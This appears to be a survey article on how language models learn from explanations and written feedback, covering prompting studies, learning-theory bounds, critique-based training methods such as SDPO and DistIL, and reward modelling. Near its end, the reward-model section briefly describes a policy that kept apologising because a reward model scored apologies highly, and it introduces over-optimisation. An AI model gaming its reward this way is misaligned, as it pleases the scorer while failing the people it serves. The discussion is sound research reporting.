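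Some explanations may add little to what a model already has. One in e-SNLI reads "Not all babies are blonde", which a pretrained model has probably learned already. One in TACRED says that "'s husband" occurs between two names that are at most five words apart. Its author wrote it for a parser, and a network that has the sentence and the label "spouse" gains little from it. TACRED also has only 169 explanations for its 42 classes, about four each, so many new sentences may have no relevant explanation to retrieve.

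### Have better language models changed this?

Hase and Bansal predicted that language models that store more knowledge will need explanations less, but that models that are better at interpreting text will benefit much more from a good explanation on some tasks. Prompting is a simple way to test this, because the explanation goes directly into the input and no weights change.

In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) added explanations to the solved examples in a prompt. The explanations improved the answers of large models but not of small ones, which fits the prediction about interpretation.

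The need for explanations has since fallen in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that contained worked solutions with prompts that only asked the model to reason step by step, using school-level maths problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH. Worked solutions clearly helped older or weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B, but not recent ones such as the larger Qwen2.5 models. Solutions written by stronger models made little difference either. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing half the words in the solutions with "XXX" did no clear harm, so the model probably made little use of them.

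Cheng and colleagues also found a measurement error that had made worked solutions look useful. Common testing software took the last number in a response as the answer, but models that saw no worked solutions often put their answer in a box earlier in the text. The worked solutions taught the models where to put the answer, and the resulting higher scores looked like better mathematics.

Explaining mistakes may be unnecessary too. In *No Need for Explanations* (2025), prompts paired wrong answers to hard maths problems with the right ones. Models of various sizes did better when the prompts left out the written reasons for each correction. A model that can already solve similar problems may be able to find the error by comparing the two answers.

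Models have had a great deal of training in mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about information that a model can't already have. Kalamang, a language with almost no text online, is a better test. Researchers had reported that a language model could learn to translate it from a grammar book in the prompt. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separates the book's grammatical explanations from its translated example sentences. Adding the explanations to the sentences raised translation quality by 0.7 points into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 into English, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. Removing the sentences lowered it by up to 8 points. The explanations contained information the models lacked, but the models couldn't use it to translate.

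More recent models still had trouble with unfamiliar rules in early 2026. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 documents containing new or obscure knowledge, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on tasks that required working out a law from data or reasoning about a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues found that models often failed because they ignored something in the document. Some of these tasks are hard even for a reader who understands every rule, so the scores understate how well the models interpreted the text.

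The best evidence that stronger models gain more from explanations comes from Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*. They grouped a model's errors on training questions by similarity and picked one from each group. A person explained the error and revised the explanation until the model corrected its answer. Another language model then condensed the 4 to 11 explanations into a short text that went before every test question. Because the text was the same for every question, it couldn't leak individual answers.

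On average across 11 models, this raised accuracy by 8.7 points on counterfactual questions, 1.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on a test of whether models follow an instruction about how to write out their reasoning. The table shows the share of the remaining errors it removed, averaged over the three smallest and the three largest Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | 14 to 72 billion parameters |
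| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual questions | 19% | 28% |
| GSM8K | 4% | 40% |
| Instructions about reasoning | 9% | 72% |

This fits the prediction, but the pattern is less regular in the Gemma family. On the instruction test, the largest Gemma model made 7% fewer errors, while the three smaller ones made 22–32% fewer. The choice of which errors to explain also mattered a great deal. When Avsian and colleagues explained the same number of randomly chosen errors, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.7 points.

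Their comparisons don't include a text condensed from the same errors and correct answers without the human explanations. Given the results in *No Need for Explanations*, such a text might have worked about as well. A prompt with the most similar solved question gave gains of 5.6, 3.2 and 8.1 points on the three tests, so explanations were the better choice on two of them. Explanations helped most on the instruction test, probably because larger models could already follow such instructions and only needed to learn that the instructions applied to the reasoning as well as the answer.

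The prediction that models will need less explanation holds up well for familiar subjects, but not for new rules and facts. Stronger models seem to interpret explanations better, though as of early 2026 they were far from reliable.

### Counting the rules that remain

Learning theory describes training as a search through a set of candidate rules, or hypotheses. Labels and explanations both eliminate candidates, so one way to compare them is to count how many candidates each leaves.

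Suppose a learner knows that the label depends on whether some integer a occurs more often in the sequence than another integer b, both between 1 and 100. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 such rules. The sequence that starts with 962 has label 1, which leaves only the rules for which a occurs more often than b. In this sequence, 17 occurs seven times, 80 and 27 twice each, seven other integers once each, and the remaining 90 not at all. If a is 17, b can be any of the other 99 integers. If a is 80 or 27, b can be any of 97, and if a is one of the seven integers that occur once, b can be any of 90. The label therefore leaves 99 + 2 × 97 + 7 × 90 = 923 rules. A label of 0 would have left the other 8,977.

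The explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27) narrows the possible rules to two, or to one if the learner knows how to read the indicator. The label doesn't distinguish between the two rules, because 80 appears more often than 40 in the input and 17 appears more often than 27.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this kind of counting into a general result about training on answers with their reasoning steps. They assume that each hypothesis h produces both an answer and a written explanation for every input, and that one hypothesis in the set, h*, produced all the training data. Their measure of how easily the data can tell h from h* is

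I(h*, h) = −log P(h and h* give the same answer and the same explanation)

where P is the probability over random inputs. A wrong hypothesis matches all of m training examples with probability e^(−m·I). If I(ε) is the smallest value of this measure among hypotheses that answer more than a share ε of inputs wrongly, then the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−m·I(ε)), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

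m ≥ (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, and we want less than a 5% chance of choosing one that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. With labels alone, I(ε) can be as low as −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so we need 986 examples. If every hypothesis that is wrong this often also gives a different explanation from h* on at least half the inputs, I(ε) is at least 0.69 and 15 examples are enough.

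If every hypothesis gives the same vacuous explanation, the explanations add nothing and we need 986 examples again. The assumption that one hypothesis reproduces every explanation also fits human data poorly. The two e-SNLI annotators who marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" gave different reasons for the same label, and a learner that keeps only rules that match both explanations would have none left.

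### When explanations restrict the model

Highlights and similar explanations don't come with a reasoning process to imitate, but they can rule out models that behave in the wrong way. The main theorem in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* covers this case. For a model h and an input x, a number φ(h, x) measures how badly h violates the explanation, with 0 for no violation. For example, φ could measure how much the prediction changes when an irrelevant word changes. Training considers only models whose average violation on k explained inputs is at most τ, and picks the one with the lowest error on n labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new data satisfies

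err(h) ≤ err(h′) + 2Rₙ(H(τ + ε)) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

Here H(τ + ε) is the set of models whose average violation on new inputs is at most τ + ε, and h′ is the most accurate model with an average violation of at most τ − ε. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on n examples. The term ε allows for the fact that training checks only k explained inputs:

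ε = 2Rₖ(G) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k)

where G is the set of violation functions φ(h, ·) for all candidate models h. The theorem assumes that the labelled and the explained inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. It doesn't assume that any model is perfect, or that the best model satisfies the explanations.

Without explanations, the first term in the same kind of bound is the error of the best model overall, and the middle term is the complexity of the whole set of models. Explanations reduce the complexity, but they can raise the error of the best remaining model if they are wrong or too strict.

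The paper calculates this reduction for linear models whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. With 100 features and an explanation that gives the direction of the correct weights to within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the complexity bound shrinks to 21% of its usual value. Because the bound falls with the square root of the number of labels, about 1/22 as many labels would give the same bound as without the explanation. But the direction of the weights determines every prediction of such a classifier, so this explanation nearly specifies the solution.

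For a network with one hidden layer, the bound improves only if the explanation fixes the input gradient to within 2B/(3m) almost everywhere, where m is the number of hidden units and B limits the total size of their output weights. With 100 units and B = 10, that is about 0.07. A highlight is much less precise, since it marks which words matter but not how much. A flexible model can also satisfy the constraint on the explained inputs and violate it elsewhere, as in Heo and colleagues' example of a network whose gradient for the shortcut was zero at every training point. In the theorem, such violations make ε large, which leaves H(τ + ε) almost as big as the original set.

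Rough explanations still helped in experiments on text classification datasets from YouTube and Yelp. The researchers took approximate gradients from simple rules, such as one that checks a review for the word "delicious". For most numbers of labels they tried, a method that combined these gradients with unlabelled text was more accurate than both training on labels alone and self-training without explanations.

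### When feedback is in words

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that makes repeated attempts and receives written feedback on each. In one example, a solution has L steps with s options each, so three steps with four options give 4³ = 64 candidate solutions. Suppose the first attempt gets step 1 right and step 2 wrong. The table shows how many candidates remain after different kinds of feedback, and how many wrong attempts a careful learner might need in the worst case before only one candidate is left.

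| Feedback | Candidates left | Wrong attempts, at worst | Growth with s and L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The solution is wrong | 63 | 63 | sᴸ |
| The first mistake is in step 2 | 12 | 9 | s × L |
| The first mistake is in step 2, which should be option C | 4 | 3 | L |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 | constant |

A learner that must choose among ten options at each of 20 steps might need nearly 10²⁰ attempts if it is told only that an attempt was wrong. It needs at most 180 if it is also told where the first mistake is.

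The last column shows the growth of what Xu and colleagues call the transfer eluder dimension, d. It is the length of the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier ones never settles what reward the next would get. Their main theorem concerns HELiX, an algorithm that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the feedback so far. If all of these agree on a best action, it takes that action, and otherwise it tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic of them. The theorem bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost over T attempts compared with always taking the best action:

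Regret(T) ≤ Õ(T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d)

N is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. If T grows 16-fold, T^(3/4) grows only 8-fold, so the bound on the average loss per attempt halves.

The theorem has three assumptions. First, the true hypothesis is in the set, and the learner can compute the reward that any hypothesis implies for any action. Second, the learner can check whether a piece of feedback is consistent with a hypothesis. Third, the feedback may be noisy, but on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

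Xu and colleagues also prove that d is never larger for written feedback than for rewards alone if the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. But d can overstate the difficulty of learning. If the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about rewards, d can be infinite even though the learner needs only one attempt.

The assumption that the learner can check feedback against a hypothesis is the hardest to guarantee in practice. In Hase and Bansal's task, two integers determine the label, and anyone who knows what they mean can use them to rule out all but one of the 9,900 rules. RoBERTa received those two integers with 5,000 training sequences and was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

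## How is written criticism turned into weight updates in a language model?

The oldest method has a language model revise an answer in response to criticism, then trains the model on the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions summarised 100 posts, and the researchers wrote a criticism of each summary. The model then used the post, summary and criticism to write 20 revisions of each summary, and a program kept the one closest in meaning to the criticism. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone, so the trained model doesn't need criticism to write a summary.

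Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test used only 100 posts and each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the gain from the criticism is uncertain.

The 2022 result did not replicate when other people wrote the criticism. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to criticise 5,000 summaries. A model trained with 100 of these criticisms did worse than the model that wrote the original summaries. The researchers think this is because their own criticism in 2022 often stated what the revision should contain, while the annotators' criticism was more varied. Picking the revision closest in meaning to the criticism was no longer better than picking at random, so they asked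 a language model which revision followed the criticism best.

With all 5,000 criticisms, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after fine-tuning on human summaries and 27.3% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. These figures can't be compared with the earlier 51% because the human summaries were much better than in 2022. Part of the improvement didn't need criticism, since raters preferred the new version 59.4% of the time when the researchers simply asked the model to improve a summary. This rose to 63.9% with criticism and to 69.1% with the best of five revisions.

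Choices between pairs of summaries were more useful than criticism. Using a reward model trained on such choices to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model beat every fine-tuned model. Using it to pick among summaries from the model trained on revisions raised the preference rate to 50.8%, so the benefits of the two kinds of feedback seem to add up. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* extends the revision method to writing programs.

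### Better revisions and better first attempts

Reinforcement learning can also use criticism. The model answers, receives criticism in the conversation and answers again, and training rewards both answers. This teaches the model to revise well, but most people want a good answer the first time. Rewarding a revision makes it more likely after the criticism. Whether it also becomes more likely as a first answer depends on how much the model relies on the same weights in both situations.

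Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way, using criticism written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, first-attempt accuracy reached 0.352, slightly below the 0.373 from rewarding single attempts without criticism. Binary Matrix, another puzzle, was an exception. First-attempt accuracy there was 0.950 with criticism and 0.125 without it, so practice in revising does sometimes improve first attempts.

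Their first method trains the model to give the revision as its first answer. Let x be the question, y₀ the first answer, c the criticism and y₁ the revision. The quantity to maximise is the average reward R of answers to x alone:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

The revisions come from a different distribution, π(· | x, y₀, c). One can still estimate J from them by weighting each revision by how much less likely it is without the criticism:

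J(π) = E[ π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, c) · R(x, y₁) ]

This is exact but hard to use, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the criticism, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A handful of revisions with unusually large weights then dominates the estimate. Song and colleagues drop the weights and use the update

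E[ A(y₁) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x) ]

where A, the advantage, is positive for revisions that training should make more likely and negative for the rest. The update no longer follows the gradient of J exactly, but training was more stable and ended at higher accuracy than with full or capped weights.

GRPO, the standard algorithm for reinforcing above-average attempts at a question, sets A to an attempt's reward minus the average of its group. Applied to revisions, this fails when the criticism works well. If 95% of revisions succeed, all eight in a group succeed with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Every reward in those groups equals the average, so they produce no update, even if all the first attempts were wrong.

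Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first attempts:

A(y₁) = R(x, y₁) − average of R(x, y₀) over the group

If two of the eight first attempts were correct, the baseline is 0.25, so each correct revision gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. With this baseline, a correct revision affects the update unless all the first attempts were correct. On Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, it did clearly better than the usual baseline. Fine-tuning on the correct revisions alone, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' method, did worse than either, since it learns nothing from revisions that fail.

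The second method trains the model to predict the criticism. It adds this loss to the reinforcement learning objective:

L_criticism = −log π(c | x, y₀)

The model learns to predict the criticism as an auxiliary target, just as agents in simulated rooms learned to predict explanations. Every failed attempt comes with criticism, which matters on a task like Binary Matrix, where the untrained model succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts. For a simplified model with fixed data, Song and colleagues prove that if a share ε of attempts succeeds, estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. Under their assumptions, predicting criticism also trains parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect.

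The table shows first-attempt accuracy. DAPO and DeepMath are collections of training problems.

| Test | Untrained | Reward, one attempt | Reward, two attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
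| MATH500, after DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, after DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME24, after DAPO | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

The gains are much smaller in mathematics than on puzzles. The test puzzles closely resemble the training puzzles, whereas the mathematics tests come from other collections. On AIME24, a competition with 30 problems, the gain over reward alone is about one problem.

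A control experiment replaced the criticism with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. Training on revisions then did much worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the criticism matters, not just the second try. However, the criticism came from a model almost 30 times larger than the one in training, and the runs with reward alone did not receive it. As with the small models that learned from PaLM's reasons, some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problem. Training on the larger model's own answers would have been a useful comparison.

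### Rescoring the original answer

SDPO, which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, needs neither a larger model nor a revision. The model answers a question, and a program returns feedback f, such as an error message or a failed test. The same model then goes over its original answer with the feedback in the prompt, and computes how likely each token would have been. Training moves the model without feedback towards the model with feedback:

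L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the answer up to token t, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far one distribution over next tokens is from another. Training holds the second distribution, q, fixed. The gradient of KL(p ‖ q) is then Σ p log(p/q) ∇ log p, because the other term, Σ p ∇ log p, is the gradient of a sum that always equals 1. Minimising L therefore has the same form as a reinforcement learning update in which each possible next token v has the advantage

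Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ]

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, someone asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the plus sign's probability is 0.6 without the feedback and 0.06 with it, its advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the probability of a closing bracket at the same position rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the bracket's advantage is log 3, or about 1.1, even though the model never wrote it. Tokens whose probability doesn't change get zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage, including the correct ones, and that advantage would be zero if every attempt in the group failed.

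The feedback can also include a correct answer from the same group of attempts, if there is one. To keep training stable, the model that receives the feedback changes more slowly than the model being trained. Without this precaution, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8% when the model receiving the feedback was frozen at its initial weights, and about 50% when it was updated slowly.

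The main test used Qwen3-8B and 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Assigning credit to individual tokens explains only part of this lead. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same value, SDPO still beat GRPO. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct answers alone, and 48.3% with both. Some of the benefit doesn't depend on written criticism, since SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was the model's own correct answers.

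### Known problems and new ones

The LiveCodeBench comparison has a serious flaw. Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 problems, using half of each problem's test cases for training and all of them for evaluation. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

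| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the problems they trained on, but not to program better, so the 48.8% measures how fast a model learns a fixed set of problems. SDPO was ahead of GRPO on those problems after 80 steps, when Hübotter and colleagues compared them, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps.

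The science questions had a proper test set from the start, and SDPO's gains on them were real but limited to the subject the model trained on. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time. Its average accuracy in the subject it trained on rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO was clearly better than GRPO in chemistry and clearly worse in tool use. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

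Results in mathematics are worse still. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using a full correct solution as feedback. Accuracy on AIME24 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Kim and colleagues trace the damage to how the model writes when it already has the solution. On 100 problems, it averaged about 13,000 tokens per answer without the solution, including 182 words like "wait", "perhaps" and "check". With the solution in the prompt, it averaged about 1,900 tokens and nine such words. Training on these shorter answers teaches the model to skip the doubts and checks it needs when it doesn't have the solution. In a simpler experiment, fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written with the solution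 in view lowered accuracy on AIME24 from 54.8% to 20.2%, while fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without it lowered accuracy only to 51.0%.

These experiments used solutions, which contain much more information than criticism does. The harm was smaller when the researchers gave the model a solution without the reasoning behind it, so criticism that only points out an error might do less damage. *STEPS* (2026) also reports falling validation accuracy on long mathematics problems, after trying more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a variant. As a repair, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes finding the sentence with the first error and training only from that sentence onwards, which leaves the valid reasoning before it alone.

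### Why a better teacher can make the student worse

Before the replication, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) had proved in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that SDPO can lower a model's expected reward even when the model is clearly better with feedback than without it.

The proof uses three possible answers. With feedback, the model gives the excellent answer far more often and almost never gives the mediocre one, which raises its expected reward from 0.4 to 0.575.

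| Answer | Reward | Without feedback | With feedback | After a step with SDPO's loss | After a step with DistIL's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 1 | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.523 | 0.545 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.310 |
| Expected reward | | 0.400 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.418 |

Under an idealised update (a natural gradient step), SDPO's loss multiplies each probability by the ratio between the two columns raised to a power, here 0.1, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The mediocre answer has by far the lowest ratio, 1/12, so it loses the most probability. Rescaling distributes that lost probability among the other answers in proportion to their probabilities. The bad answer starts three times as likely as the excellent one, so it gains more, and the expected reward falls.

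If the model with feedback never changed, further steps would eventually raise the reward to 0.575. In SDPO it usually changes along with the model in training, so a few bad steps can also make the target worse.

Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, reverses the roles of the two distributions. For each position it minimises the cross-entropy

H(q, p) = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

where q is the distribution with feedback and p the one without. Under the same idealised update, a small step now moves every probability the same fraction of the way from p to q. In the table it is a tenth of the way, and the expected reward rises by a tenth of the difference, from 0.400 to about 0.418. This loss also needs only sample answers from q, not its probabilities, so the source could be a person or a closed commercial model.

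DistIL also changes how early decisions get credit. SDPO compares the two distributions at each token and treats everything before that token as given. If a program's first line commits it to a bad approach but the two distributions differ only 30 lines later, SDPO corrects the later lines and leaves the first one alone. DistIL adds a term that makes a token less likely if it leads to text where the distributions differ greatly. In a two-step problem that Agrawal and colleagues constructed, learning ends at an expected reward of 1/3 without this term and 2/5 with it.

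In their experiments, DistIL did slightly better than SDPO. Across four sciences, Qwen3-8B reached 76.1% after five hours of training with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, but this test followed SDPO's set-up, so it has the same flaw. The mathematics experiment is more informative. Agrawal and colleagues trained on 738 problems that a smaller Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, using reference solutions as feedback, and tested on separate competitions. GRPO learned nothing because no attempt earned a reward. On AIME25, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with the smaller model and 1.4 with the larger.

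Measurements by Adhinarta and colleagues support the objection to SDPO but raise doubts about half of the remedy. They used cosine similarity to compare each method's update with the direction that would raise reward on new problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposed ones. On the three models in the programming results table, SDPO scored −0.17, 0.01 and 0.06, while GRPO scored 0.12, 0.07 and 0.42.

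Adhinarta and colleagues also tested OPSD, which gives the model a reference solution as feedback. In their implementation, OPSD's loss has the same gradient at each token as DistIL's, apart from a cap on large differences, but it lacks DistIL's term for early decisions. All 24 versions they tried on Qwen3 models produced updates that pointed away from the direction that would help on new problems. Agrawal and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model with feedback earns more reward on the training questions, which doesn't imply that imitating it will help on others. Adhinarta and colleagues didn't test DistIL itself or the methods of Song and colleagues.

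### Criticising one action at a time

In tasks with many steps, such as a conversation with a customer, a single reward at the end gives little information about which step went wrong. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the language model to criticise its own individual actions. The same model fills several roles, with a different prompt for each.

The model plays three roles. In the first, it reads the situation and a proposed action, then writes a short description of what is likely to happen next and how the task will end. It learns this from single steps. After each real step, it combines what happened with its own description of what will follow, and trains on the combined text as the target for the step before. Information about a final failure can therefore reach earlier actions, even though the model never trains on whole conversations.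 In the second role, it turns such a description into criticism of the action, and in the third, it revises the action. Training then makes the revised action a′ more likely in the original situation s, with the loss −log π(a′ | s).

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. τ-bench simulates customer service, and training used only its retail scenarios.

| Method | Hard mathematics | 20 Questions | τ-bench, retail | τ-bench, airline |
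| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 52.5% | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| Variant of SDPO | 57.1% | 10.4% | 24% | 14% |
| Critic picks the best of several actions | 56.4% | 24.2% | 29% | 19% |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56.2% | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |

The methods in the third and last rows both use a trained critic that writes text, but only the last revises the action in response to that text. Comparing them shows how much the written criticism adds beyond the critic's verdict. Revision added 13 points on retail conversations, but only 5 with a 32-billion-parameter model, and less than 1 on 20 Questions. The last method did no better than the simpler ones on mathematics, which involves a single action and so doesn't benefit from criticising actions one at a time.

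Hong and colleagues also tested how well the critic's text predicts success by having another model convert it into a probability. On retail conversations, these predictions explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, up from 18% before training. A critic that outputs only a number explained 41%, so the written criticism was less accurate as a forecast, but it gave the model feedback it could act on.

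### When the model can't use the feedback, or the feedback is wrong

All these methods except predicting the criticism depend on the model giving a better answer when it has the feedback. In 2022 this required a very large model. Scheurer and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with about 9% for a version with 6.7 billion parameters and about 1% for smaller ones. By 2026, Song and colleagues could train an eight-billion-parameter model on its own revisions.

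How well SDPO works depends on the starting model. Among the Qwen3 models, its lead over GRPO grew with model size, but Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On the smallest Qwen3 model, a mixture of 90% GRPO and 10% SDPO worked much better than SDPO alone. These comparisons used the same problems for training and testing, so they show that larger models learn a set of problems faster from feedback, but not that they generalise better. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that in mathematics, SDPO reduced the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction training, to zero within 20 steps.

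Much less is known about wrong feedback. Hübotter and colleagues list misleading feedback as a limitation but don't measure its effect. In the closest experiment, from their study of OPSD, Adhinarta and colleagues replaced the reference solution with the solution to a different problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer without long written reasoning, but allowed that reasoning in the copy that received the solution. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 19.3% to 33.1% with the right solution, 33.2% with the wrong one and 44.6% with no solution. When the copy couldn't use long reasoning either, accuracy stayed between 19% and 21% in all three cases.

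The wrong solution did no extra harm only because the right one didn't help. The model had learned to reason at length from a copy of itself that already did so. We therefore can't infer from this result what wrong feedback does in a method that depends on the feedback.

The formulas suggest that wrong criticism will affect the methods differently. If a faulty test case leads the model with feedback to reject a correct token, SDPO gives that token the same −2.3 as a real mistake, because its loss contains no reward that could reveal the error. Training on revisions has some protection, because if bad criticism turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the revision earns no reward and its advantage is zero or negative. This works only if the reward is independent of the criticism. In creative writing, a language model may supply both, so the same misjudgement could affect both. Predicting the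 criticism has no such check, since the model learns to reproduce whatever the critic writes, including its mistakes.

### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Criticism can also improve a model's output without changing its weights. In Feedback Descent, a language model repeatedly rewrites a text, such as a prompt, in response to written feedback from comparisons between two versions. In GEPA, a language model reads records of attempts along with their feedback and proposes a better prompt, and the method keeps the versions that work best on different examples. Both methods produce text that people can read and edit, and both work with models whose weights are not public.

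Song and colleagues used Feedback Descent as a baseline for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Knights and Knaves it reached 0.055, no better than the untrained model's 0.058. On MATH500 it added four or five points, about a quarter of the gain from training with rewards. It did better at story writing, scoring 8.25 out of 10 on LitBench, compared with 6.83 from training with rewards and 8.80 from training on revisions. A prompt can apparently convey what readers like, but it can't give a small model the skill to solve logic puzzles. The story prompt didn't transfer well to WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing. It scored 5.30 there, below the untrained model's 5.71.

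A prompt also has limited room. Hübotter and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves. One version kept feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt and dropped the oldest when space ran out, after about 1,000 attempts. The other used SDPO to update the weights after every 16 attempts at the same problem. Within 2,750 attempts, the prompt version found a solution in 35.6% of runs and SDPO in 53.2%. Repeated sampling without feedback succeeded in 41.5%, so on these problems a long record of past errors in the prompt was worse than none. The flaw in the LiveCodeBench comparison doesn't affect this test, because the aim was to solve these particular problems and SDPO is good at learning problems one at a time.

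## Can explained judgements make scarce expert feedback go further?

No program can reliably check whether a short story is good or a research plan is sensible. An expert can, but cannot check the 100,000 or more outputs that a model may produce during training. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements, mostly preferences between two answers, and use it to score the remaining outputs.

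The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) use in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the probability that a person prefers y₀ to y₁ is

P(y₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

If y₀ scores one point higher, the probability is 73%. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the actual choices. The choices don't show whether facts, tone or length decided them, so the reward model can learn a shortcut. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score answers containing apologies higher. The policy kept apologising because this earned reward, and training collapsed.

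### Why more training can make answers worse

Over-optimisation is the point at which a policy gains score from a reward model while the real judge rates it lower. To limit it, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / λ)

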